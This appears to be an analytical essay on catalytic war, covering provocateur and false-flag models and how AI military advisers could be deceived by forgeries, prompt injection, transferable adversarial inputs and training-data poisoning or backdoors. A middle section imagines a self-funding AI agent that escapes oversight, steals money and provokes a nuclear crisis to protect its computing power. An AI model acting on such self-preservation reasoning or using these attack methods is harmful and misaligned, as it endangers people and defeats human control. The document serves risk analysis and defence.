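Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who knows the cost c of A's leader but not that of B's. Before the leaders choose, the extremist can send a public message without reducing his own payoff. One real example they give of such a message is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000. A hawkish extremist, or provocateur, wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. Everyone knows this, so it is odd that anyone would pay attention to the message.

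B's leader listens because the provocateur does not always speak. If A's leader is firmly hawkish or dovish, a provocation only makes B more hostile, so the provocateur keeps quiet. The provocateur gains from speaking only when A's leader is wavering and could turn hawkish. On hearing the message, B's leader infers that A is about to turn hawkish and does the same unless the cost is very high. A's leader already knows A's own costs and learns nothing about them from the message, but sees that B has heard it and will probably arm, and so arms too.

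Suppose, for illustration, that μ is 2, d is 6, and each leader's cost c is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. With no provocateur, each leader turns hawkish a third of the time, and both stay peaceful 44% of the time. A leader of A whose cost is 4 turns hawkish only if B seems more than 50% likely to do so. That leader stays peaceful when there is no provocateur but turns hawkish after a provocation, when B is hawkish 60% of the time. The overall chance that both stay peaceful falls to 36%, even though provocations occur only about 10% of the time.

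The provocateur does part of the damage by staying silent. When no provocation comes, B's leader can rule out that A is wavering. Waverers would have stayed peaceful if left alone, so ruling them out makes B slightly more suspicious, and in the example B's chance of turning hawkish rises from 33% to 35%. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, however hawkish A's leader is.

The rival states can't simply agree to ignore the provocateur's message. Each would like the other to stand down, whatever it plans to do itself, so a promise of restraint proves little. A leader who doesn't react may also look weak at home. A second provocateur, based in state B, does not always make matters worse, because state A's leader learns something about B when that provocateur stays silent.

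The provocateur has no influence when μ is larger than d. Each leader then gains more by being aggressive towards an opponent who gives way than he loses by giving way himself. Anything that made B more hawkish would lead A to back down, which is the opposite of what the provocateur wants. A message also fails if B is quite likely to retreat in response to aggression. And a provocateur who has misjudged A's leader may make B aggressive while A stays peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find that an ill-informed provocateur is more likely to gain when tension is already high, which fits the earlier point that worsening a crisis is easier than starting one.

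This provocateur has the preferences of an ally of A. A catalyst that wants both sides to be hawkish, by contrast, would send the provocation whatever the mood of A's leader, so B could infer nothing about A from it. Baliga and Sjöström use the same reasoning to show why a pacifist, who wants both sides to be dovish and would always send the calming message, cannot calm two frightened rivals with words alone. They do not discuss this kind of catalyst, but their reasoning applies to it too. If it spoke openly, both rivals could ignore it, so it has to make its message look like evidence from somewhere else. This gives it a reason to hide besides the fear of punishment.

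Exposing the third party may not end the crisis. After the 2008 Mumbai attack, Indian officials distinguished between Pakistan's civilian government, which they believed had no part in it, and the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence agency, but tension still rose. In the model, a provocation works even though everyone knows who made it, because each leader reacts to what the other will probably do next.

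### Hiding behind the usual suspect

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky studied attackers who hope that someone else will take the blame. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then receives a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of malicious code. The signal may miss a real attack, point to the wrong attacker or indicate an attack that never happened.

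An attacker gains x from striking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so it strikes when x is greater than the increase in its risk of retaliation. The defender gains y from retaliating but loses 1 if the target is innocent, so it retaliates when it thinks the probability that the suspect is guilty is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure.

The central result is that one attacker's aggression protects the others. If North Korea attacks more often, the victim of an ambiguous attack has more reason to suspect North Korea and less reason to suspect anyone else. The other attackers then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

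The model also predicts that, other things being equal, a false-flag attacker prefers to pose as someone who is aggressive and easy to detect, identify and copy. The paper's example is the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence had carried it out using North Korean internet addresses.

A defender can also blame the wrong party when nobody has forged evidence. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

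The model supports Kahn's point that an obvious suspect gives a third power cover, but it leaves out the motive of a catalyst like C, which wants the defender to strike the wrong state. The model's attackers gain nothing when the defender strikes someone else, and they use false flags only to escape punishment.

One extra term, which Baliga and colleagues do not include, would cover this case. Let G be C's gain if A retaliates against B, q the amount by which C's act raises the chance of that, and r the amount by which it raises the chance of retaliation against C. If C has no other reason to act, provoking A pays when

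G × q > r.

Suppose the act raises the chance of A striking B by 20 percentage points and the chance of C being punished by 2. The act is then worthwhile for C if the strike would gain it more than a tenth of what it would lose from retaliation. For a state that would lose its cities, a tenth of that loss is still larger than almost any gain. For a militant group with no territory, the gain could easily be large enough. A good chance of escaping blame therefore tempts actors more when they have little to lose.

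If A comes to believe that outsiders often pose as B, it will also find evidence against B less convincing, so catalysts would do best when few people expected them. Baliga and colleagues think such doubt may help explain why the United States has been slow to retaliate for cyberattacks traced to China, since China's reputation makes it an obvious country for others to impersonate.

Better detection can weaken deterrence. In one invented example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but when a signal points to Israel, Iran is 76% sure and retaliates. Iran then improves its sensors and detects the attacks it had been missing, but the signals from them point to Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer trust signals that point to Saudi Arabia, so it stops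 retaliating against the Saudis. The Saudis then attack more often, and because some of their attacks produce signals that point to Israel, Iran's confidence in those signals falls to 67%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

This is a bad outcome for Iran, because a defender that doubts all its evidence is easy to attack, but it would also frustrate a catalyst, because such a defender is hard to provoke. A government that commits in advance to punishing attacks firmly will deter more of them, but it also gives C a more dependable reaction to exploit. Baliga and colleagues find that even a government able to make such a commitment may do best to retaliate less when the attribution is especially ambiguous.

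Very precise evidence has a drawback too. Suppose American investigators learn that only North Korean hackers use a certain snippet of code. They can then be certain that an attack containing it is North Korean, but an attack without it looks more like a false alarm, so they hesitate. In the paper's example, North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. A catalyst that knew about the snippet could plant it, which would make the investigators certain that North Korea was responsible.

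### An AI agent that pays its own way

Panda's candidate is what he calls self-sovereign AI, a system that can earn enough to sustain and extend its own operation without human help. It might do small paid jobs for people or other agents, or steal from badly protected banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. It would use the proceeds to rent computing power wherever it could. This would make it much harder to stop than a model running in its developer's own data centre, which the developer can switch off.

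In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of the confined environments where developers tested them, Panda wrote that a self-funding agent was probably getting closer and that its mere existence would open a new path to catalytic war. He noted that earlier work on AI and catalytic war had assumed people would be in charge.

The agent would not need access to nuclear weapons or their control systems. It could pay a militia to start violence on a disputed border between two nuclear states, forge messages from one government to the other, make deepfakes, or pose as a trusted online analyst. Panda also imagines it carrying out a cyberattack on one state and planting evidence against the other.

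The agent's motive is clearest in Panda's case about computing power. Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are competing to regulate advanced AI and the computers it runs on, and the new rules begin to threaten the infrastructure that the agent uses. A crisis between A and B would then be useful to the agent. Panda describes the states as competing over regulation, but the motive would be stronger if they were regulating jointly, because a crisis could wreck the cooperation that the rules depended on. The agent needs computing power for whatever else it is doing, so it could have this motive without hating anyone or having war as a goal.

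To do this, the agent must earn a steady income for months, move between suppliers before anyone shuts it down, hide its payments and identity, and deceive professional intelligence services, which presumably have capable AI of their own. These tasks are difficult, and an agent that breaks out of a test environment has shown only a small part of the ability they require.

For the argument to hold, the agent must also pursue its own continued operation, or something that depends on it, over a long period. It must foresee that a crisis would delay regulation, and any training it has had against harming people must fail to stop it. Panda accepts that reasonably well-aligned agents should not set out to cause a nuclear war, but he worries that ordinary-looking goals, such as acquiring more computing power or competing with other agents, could lead to strange and harmful choices.

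The agent would also gain less than it might seem to, because a crisis could make both governments tighten their control over data centres, especially if either suspected a cyberattack. It would probably consider easier ways to keep running first, such as moving to a country with weaker rules.

Discovery would have different consequences for such an agent than for a state. A and B would have no obvious city to bomb, and they might not be able to find every copy of the agent. Finding it might not clear B either. Panda warns that A's leaders, frightened and unsure who was behind the agent, might conclude that B was controlling it. An agent with no known owner could therefore look like more evidence against the enemy, whereas a human catalyst, once identified, gives the rivals someone else to blame.

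### Wanting a crisis and getting a war

Few actors would want a nuclear war that they might not survive. An AI agent trying to protect its computing power would have particular reason to avoid one, because it depends on power stations, data centres, a working payments system and a supply of new chips. A war between the countries that provide these would endanger them all. The remaining candidates are people who want mass destruction and actors so far from the fighting that they expect to escape its effects.

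The usual reply is that C would want only a crisis. Pakistan's militants gained from troop movements, the ally needs only a show of support from its patron, and the AI agent needs only a breakdown in regulation. The danger is then that C could misjudge where the crisis will stop.

Suppose C gains G from a crisis that stops short of war and loses L if it grows into one. If w is C's own estimate of the chance of war, provoking the crisis looks worthwhile when

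w < G / (G + L).

If war would harm C 99 times as much as the crisis would benefit it, C will go ahead whenever it estimates the chance of war at below 1%. That estimate may be badly wrong. If several actors are considering a provocation, the one that thinks the risk is smallest is the most likely to try it, so the estimate behind an actual attempt will tend to be too low.

Smaller wars repeatedly drew in the United States and the Soviet Union on opposite sides, but none led to a war between the two, which can make the risk of such escalation look low. Kempkey and colleagues instead attribute this record to leaders managing a risk that was high throughout, sometimes only barely. Leaders had direct lines of communication and hours in which to decide, and both sides recognised the limits that nuclear weapons set. A catalyst who counted on the same restraint today would be assuming that these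 conditions still hold. Kempkey and colleagues think AI may weaken them by shortening the time for decisions and corrupting information, though they acknowledge that it could also help governments manage crises.

The reply makes a catalyst believable, but fewer actors would gain from provoking both rivals than from provoking one. An actor who wants a contained crisis benefits if one government stays calm. In 2008 Pakistan's alarm subsided because the real Indian foreign minister could truthfully say that he had made no call. If C had frightened Delhi as well, it would have had much less reason to expect the crisis to stop. Alarming both rivals makes most sense for the few actors who want a war or would not much mind one.

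A more cautious catalyst could still alarm both rivals by mistake. C might prepare false material for A's adviser alone, without knowing that B's adviser read the same sources and had the same weakness. It would then start a larger crisis than the one it had judged safe.

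## False material shown to both advisers in a crisis

C can mislead an adviser that officials already use by slipping false material among the reports, pictures and posts it reads, without touching the model or its training. The advisers' shared lineage matters little if the material is a forgery good enough to fool people too, but it can matter a great deal if the material exploits a quirk of the model.

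### Forgeries and adversarial inputs

Fabricated evidence is a false document, image, recording or data set that could deceive a careful person as well as a model. An adversarial input exploits the way a model processes information and would usually not deceive a careful person.

Suppose C starts with a real satellite photograph of an empty field in B. If C pastes in missile launchers with convincing shadows, the result is fabricated evidence, because an analyst who has only this picture may well believe it. C could instead change the colour of each pixel very slightly, in a pattern that leads a model to report launchers. This is an adversarial input, and the analyst would still see an empty field.

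A document can also carry an adversarial input. A dull report on port traffic might contain an instruction for any AI that reads it, placed where a human reader is unlikely to look. The instruction might tell the adviser to leave out the paragraph explaining that a troop movement is an exercise. Researchers call this prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that it can work because a language model receives the user's request and the document as one continuous text and may obey an instruction wherever it appears. A person who noticed the instruction would recognise the trick. If the visible report were also false, the file would be both a forgery and an adversarial input.

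Adversarial inputs and forgeries call for different checks. An analyst can expose altered pixels in seconds by opening the original photograph, but needs a second source to expose a good forgery. An adversarial input therefore works only while nobody looks at the original, which is most likely when an adviser is summarising thousands of items. It is also incriminating, because an instruction hidden in a document is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

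### How readily models accept forgeries

Models are fairly good at detecting a false claim presented on its own. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three models use a seven-point scale to rate 466 credible news items and 490 false claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. All three rated the credible items more than two points higher on average.

Fabricated evidence can make AI models rate false claims as more believable. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims, some crude and some subtle, then write evidence for each and revise it over several rounds. They asked seven models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, with and without the evidence. The evidence raised ratings by 93% on average. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 to 3.91, Llama3-8B's from 2.00 to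 3.39 and that of Alibaba's Qwen-turbo from 2.03 to 4.05. First drafts of the evidence had almost no effect, and GPT-5's ratings fell slightly after it read them. After revision, a single piece of evidence raised GPT-5's ratings by 85%.

The models could not look anything up, and human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, so it was not obviously foolish for the models to give a claim more credit after seeing evidence for it. The experiment shows that a model on its own offers little protection against a forgery that people would also find credible. It does not show that models are more gullible than people, because the experts rated only the evidence.

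More capable models were not reliably safer either. Qwen-turbo rated the false claims 23% higher when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. Wan and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads a model to check whether the evidence is consistent with itself, as a well-made forgery is, instead of checking it against other facts. The forgeries also changed the models' advice. On 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations after reading them, often from a cautious one to a riskier one.

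These models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and all became more credulous. With a forgery of this quality, C would therefore not need A's and B's advisers to share a lineage. The same forgery might also deceive the human analysts on both sides, as it could have done before they had AI advisers. But such a forgery is now cheaper to produce, since a commercial model wrote all of the evidence in this experiment.

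An adviser may also act on material that it has marked as doubtful. Kanaan and colleagues gave five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules, along with a user's request to deal with them. When a model had rated a notice untrustworthy, it still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Intelligence officers ask for assessments more often than payments, so we can infer little from these figures about how often a military adviser would go wrong. They do suggest that a warning in an adviser's answer may not affect its recommendation. Making the model rate a notice before acting on it reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average.

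### The analyst who has never been wrong

A forgery is more persuasive when it comes from a trusted source, and one of Panda's scenarios for a self-funding AI agent relies on this. The agent poses as an anonymous human analyst who follows B's missile programme online. Its posts are accurate, journalists cite them, and A's intelligence service quietly reads them. During a crisis, the agent publishes invented but consistent evidence that B has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. A's analysts believe it because the account has never been wrong. They conclude that A would now have less warning of an attack, and A raises its readiness.

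A perfect record is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because a patient deceiver would build one too. Suppose that there are 100 such accounts, and that deceivers with access to real intelligence run two of them. Those two make no mistakes before the crisis, and neither do about ten of the 98 run by honest amateurs. Deceivers then run 2% of all the accounts but about a sixth of those with perfect records. The numbers are invented, but deceivers will be overrepresented among perfect records wherever they are better informed than the people they imitate.

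Language models would probably weigh such an account by how authoritative its source appears. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models from four families pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact about an invented person, building or event. They measured how likely each model was to choose each answer, then how far that probability moved when they named a source for each table. Government agencies carried the most weight, followed by newspapers, while private individuals and social media users carried the least. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and all 13 tended to favour social media accounts with more followers and newspapers with a larger circulation.

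This ranking would at first work against an anonymous account, particularly if B's government denied the story. But in the same experiments, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference. If newspapers picked up the post, the claim would appear many times, sometimes under a newspaper's name. The governments in the experiments were also fictional and had nothing at stake, so the results do not show how A's adviser would treat a denial from an enemy. Models from different families mostly ranked sources similarly, so here too a shared lineage seems to add little.

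In Panda's version only A is deceived. Suppose B's analysts and their adviser also read the account, and on the same day it reports that A has loaded nuclear weapons onto its bombers. Each government now has a frightening post about the other from a source with a perfect record. But each also knows that the post about its own forces is false, which gives it a reason to disbelieve the post about its enemy.

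The advisers may not notice this. If B's adviser runs on a network without nuclear secrets, it has no record of where the warheads are and may present both posts as the work of a reliable analyst. Someone with access to that secret would have to read both posts and make the connection. A small group of leaders and commanders might do so within minutes, while a large staff working in separate compartments could take longer. C could avoid this problem by running two accounts, one for each government, but that would be two conventional deceptions. Panda also concedes that the scenario assumes A is not using comparably capable AI, which might compare the post with other satellite pictures.

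### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Each adversarial input exploits a weakness in a particular model, but C could still use one against both advisers if it transfers, meaning that an attack built on one model also works on another. The best-known demonstration with language models is Zou and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used openly available models to find strings of text that made those models answer requests they would normally refuse, and the strings also worked on closed models whose weights the researchers had never seen. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues report in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that strings built on a single open model, Vicuna, had a success rate of around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

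Gupta and colleagues explain transfer with a simplified pair of models. The first turns an input x into a long list of internal numbers, φ(x), and combines them with a list of weights, w, to produce its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second model gives exactly the same output as the first for every input, but its internal numbers are a rotated version of the first model's. If an attacker changes the input by a small amount δ, both models compute f(x + δ) and make the same mistake, so the attack transfers perfectly.

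If the attacker could add δ to the first model's internal numbers, that model's output would change by w · δ. The same addition would change the second model's output by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. The two changes match only if the rotation happens to line up with w. For a random rotation of 4,096 internal numbers, Gupta and colleagues' formula gives a typical effect on the second model of little more than 1% of the effect on the first, and it is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

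C can only supply inputs, so the first case is the relevant one. Real models never agree on everything, but two models trained on similar data for similar purposes will give many of the same answers, some of them wrong. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Alterations to a picture that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others about as often, but alterations to one classifier's internal numbers mostly didn't work on the others.

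### Refusals, obedience and misreading

Most research on transfer, including that of Zou and colleagues, tests whether attacks can get past a model's refusals. A model that can be persuaded to explain how to make a weapon will not necessarily mistake a military exercise for an invasion, so these results show only how well attacks can transfer between models. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks built on a Qwen model succeeded 21% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% against GPT-4.1, 36% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% against Google's open model Gemma.

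Hidden instructions are closer to C's purpose, because an adviser that obeys one may give its user a distorted summary, but they transfer much less well between model families. Hofer and colleagues developed theirs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and hid them in the emails, calendars and files that an AI assistant had to read. An instruction worked if the assistant did something its user had not asked for, such as sending an email. The most transferable kind worked 36% of the time on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 30% on one with 235 billion. Instructions developed on the small model worked less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

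These figures give a rough idea of how much C gains when both advisers come from the same model family. Suppose A's adviser were the smaller of those two Qwen models and B's the larger. The same instruction would work on both about 11% of the time if success on one were independent of success on the other, and about 30% of the time if the successes overlapped as much as possible. With GPT-5 as B's adviser, it would work on both less than 2% of the time, even with maximum overlap. All these rates are on the high side because the researchers tried only instructions that had already succeeded on the small model.

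Newer models are still vulnerable to hidden instructions. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that an average of 19.6% of hidden-instruction attacks succeeded. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Hofer and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, succeeded against GPT-5 less than 5% of the time, even when the attacker could practise on GPT-5 itself. Success rates depend so heavily on the tasks and the attack that none of these figures can be used to estimate the risk to a military adviser.

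The most direct evidence on misreading comes from pictures. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 100 photographs to try to make a model describe a different scene, while keeping the changes so slight that the photographs still looked much the same to a person. For a picture of a duck, the target description was a rusty metal object half under water. They made the alterations using only open models, then showed the pictures to three commercial ones.

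| Share of altered pictures | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description roughly resembled the false scene | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| Description matched at least one of three key words | 88% | 81% | 73% |
| Description matched all three key words | 19% | 16% | 10% |

The first row uses a loose test, which a description could pass with a similarity score of 0.3 out of 1. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not report how often one picture misled two models. But if all three models saw the same 100 pictures, at least 74 must have misled both GPT-5 and Gemini on the loose test, and at least 57 must have misled both GPT-5 and Claude. On the strictest test, there were so few successes that no picture may have misled two models. C needs a result between the loose and strictest tests, since a false report of missile launchers has to get one particular object right but not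 the whole scene.

These are high rates for models from three competing companies. Although a Qwen model had helped to guide it, the attack succeeded less often on two other Qwen models (53% and 72% of pictures on the loose test) than on GPT-5 (93%). However, the pictures were small everyday photographs. Satellite analysts work with much larger images and often compare several dates, and an alteration might not work under those conditions.

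The result also shows why tests of refusals are a poor guide to whether models will misread altered pictures. Gupta and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which pictures that broke down one model's refusals failed to do so on others. Those studies would have led readers to expect altered pictures to be harmless to unrelated advisers. The difference may be because models from different companies learn similar ways of recognising what a picture shows, while each company trains its model to refuse in its own way.

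### Rehearsing on a public ancestor

If A and B have both fine-tuned the same open model, C can download it too. C can then test its material in private as often as it likes, without leaving failed attempts in either government's records. Because C would not know exactly how A and B had changed the model, it could also fine-tune several copies and keep only material that worked on all of them.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested how much of a weakness survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of eight open models for five tasks, including mathematics and programming. Attacks built on a model's own ancestor transferred to it better than attacks built on an unrelated model. Fine-tuning seems to weaken a simple attack but not one designed to account for it. An adapted version of the 2023 technique had average success rates of 9% to 40% on the fine-tuned models, depending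 on the ancestor, while the method the researchers designed for this situation had rates of 63% to 89%.

The lowest of those figures, 63%, was for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, which is closely related to the Llama model that the Chinese researchers turned into ChatBIT. Tan and colleagues could also use what happened inside the original model to predict, with an accuracy of about 75% or more, whether an attack would work on a fine-tuned version. A catalyst who could do the same would have some idea of its chances before it began. But the experiment measured refusals, and the attack may exploit behavior that the original developer instilled through safety training. Fine-tuning might be more likely to remove a tendency to misjudge military evidence, particularly when the new training material consists of such evidence.

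Some evidence on misreading comes from simpler systems. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examined image classifiers that developers had fine-tuned from public models, in more than 20,000 comparisons. An attacker with only the original public model's weights was almost as good at fooling the finished classifier as one with full access to it. A classifier picks a label from a list and does not weigh evidence or write a report, so the result applies best to an adviser's first step, recognising what a picture contains.

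Distillation may give C a weaker version of the same advantage. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that distillation made attacks built on the student transfer better to the teacher, even when the teacher's answers included no responses to harmful requests. The finding matters for the United States and China because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. If the American agencies' accusations are correct, C could rehearse on a downloaded DeepSeek model that is both an ancestor of Chinese military advisers and a student of American ones. Nobody has shown that the student resembles its teachers closely enough for this to work, and this experiment, like the earlier one, was about refusals.

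An input that exploits one model may fail on another from the same family. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied inputs that make a model produce output so long that it ties up the operator's computers. These inputs transferred poorly even between versions of Llama, but well between models fine-tuned on the same data. Two advisers built on different base models might therefore still share a weakness if both were trained on the same examples.

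### What C cannot rehearse

The operator of a military adviser adds standing instructions (often called a system prompt), software that filters inputs and a store of documents to the public ancestor, and C can see none of these additions. Hofer and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the assistant's design, which C would not have. They also varied how much the attacker knew about the task. Hidden instructions that they had refined against GPT-5 on office work, banking and team messages failed every time when GPT-5 was booking travel. The same change of task made little difference against the small Qwen model. A capable adviser whose task is unfamiliar to the attacker is therefore a much harder target than these success rates suggest.

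Filters may partly explain why commercial models did better than downloadable ones in *JailBound*, though the paper also cites differences in size and safety training. A military could add its own filters and strip hidden text from documents before the adviser reads them. Fine-tuning a model for a single task also helps. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that models fine-tuned for summarising obeyed hidden instructions much less often, but still obeyed some. The models in that test were small and old, and an adviser that officials consult on many kinds of question cannot be so specialised.

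These filters do nothing against a forgery, because it contains no hidden text to remove. Wan and colleagues had a second model describe what each piece of evidence seemed intended to make the reader believe before the main model read the evidence. Belief in the false claims fell by 32% on average when GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, but GPT-4.1 had also written the forgeries. Belief fell by only 11% when a Qwen model wrote them, which is probably a better guide to a case where A does not know which model C used to write its forgery.

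More suspicion can also make an adviser less useful. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini 3.6 Flash to expect misinformation, its harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. In a crisis, an adviser that wary might dismiss a true report that B was standing down.

Secret information is the best protection against forgery. The models in these experiments had little or nothing to compare the false material with, whereas A has its own satellites, intercepted messages and informants. A forged picture has to match all of these sources, and C cannot know what they show. But if cloud covers the base or A's next satellite pass is six hours away, the forgery may be the newest evidence A has. If B has fewer satellites than A, this will happen to B more often, and the same forged picture may mislead B's adviser for hours after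 A has rejected it.

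## Material planted in what both advisers learn from or look up

Long before a crisis, C could plant material that changes how an adviser later interprets true evidence. This is a form of data poisoning, which means planting material in what a model learns from or looks up so that it later gives wrong answers. C could plant the material in the public text developers use to train their models, in the weights of an open model that others build on, or in the documents an adviser retrieves to answer a question.

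Most poisoning experiments concern backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a kind of request, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

### Getting text into the training data

Developers cannot read all of the billions of pages they train on. For years, researchers assumed that an attacker could get a page into the collection, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how it might happen. Many image collections were lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded the pictures afresh. Some addresses belonged to expired domains, so a new owner could supply different pictures. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have replaced 0.01% of the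 images in either of two very large collections. They also found that a false edit made just before a snapshot of Wikipedia would stay in the copy developers train on, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes.

At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and six began checking that downloaded files still matched the originals.

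Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether comments left by strangers on ordinary web pages would reach a model's training data. About 3.4% of the pages in a large public crawl of the web carried comments. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. The chance of getting through all three stages is

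0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or roughly one page in 750. An attacker who wanted 250 planted documents in the final collection would have to try nearly 190,000 pages. A government could manage that with automated posting, but it would leave a great deal of evidence in public. The researchers posted nothing on real websites and tested only one openly published set of filters, so a large company's filters might let through more or less.

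### What 250 documents can do

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text. On that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because even a tiny percentage of their training text is a lot of text.

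The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. These documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about one part in 600,000 of the training text.

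In smaller experiments with other behaviours, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and another made fine-tuned versions of Llama and GPT-3.5 answer harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Making a model produce gibberish is very different from giving it a false belief about B. If A's adviser answered a question about B's missiles with gibberish, A's analysts would conclude that the adviser was broken. The trigger phrase was also artificial, so nothing else in the training text contradicted what the poisoned documents taught. A false claim about a real country's forces has to compete with everything else in the training text about them, and the number of poisoned documents needed may grow with the amount of that text.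 Anthropic describes the experiment as using "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant.

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with up to 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then putting them through clean post-training. The backdoor made a model working as a computer assistant run a command chosen by the attacker. In one version, the trigger was ordinary-looking text that the victim's own request would contain. With this trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker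 had to insert into the model's input, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never ran the command, and they scored normally on tests of ability.

An ordinary trigger would suit C because officials would use it themselves when they asked about B's forces in a crisis, so C would not have to send them anything. But the poison, at 0.1% of this training text, came to about 100 million word fragments, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained. The attack still worked occasionally when the poison was cut to about half a million fragments. Counting 32 attempts also overstates the threat, since an analyst in a hurry may ask a question only once or twice.

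### From a false fact to a false judgement

A general leaning is easier to plant than a backdoor is to design, but it seems to fade. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights ranked the favoured company above its rival in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean material, the gap shrank from 19 points to less than 3, though the smallest model kept more of its bias.

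Hu and colleagues found the reverse, with their backdoor strongest in the largest model. The difference may be because clean fine-tuning trains a model on many ordinary questions, which a preference for Boeing would affect, but on few or no inputs that trigger a backdoor. A general suspicion of B would probably behave more like the preference for Boeing.

Even a firmly planted falsehood may do little to change decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements for each. In direct comparisons with the true capital, the models favoured the false one at least 95.8% of the time. The models then played a game in which a fixed rule picked the capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed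 cities. The rule picked the false capital in 2.7% to 21.3% of games, only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

The models also picked the right capital less often, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers could suggest a third city. If military questions work the same way, poisoning would make an adviser less accurate more reliably than it would push its errors in the direction C wanted. Teaching the models the correct facts afterwards fixed their direct answers but not the decisions that depended on those facts.

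The same researchers tested a falsehood that had actually circulated, and the result is more useful to C. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. A Qwen model trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. When asked for a public briefing, the model included the arrests in seven of nine answers. It often repeated the story without the number 183.

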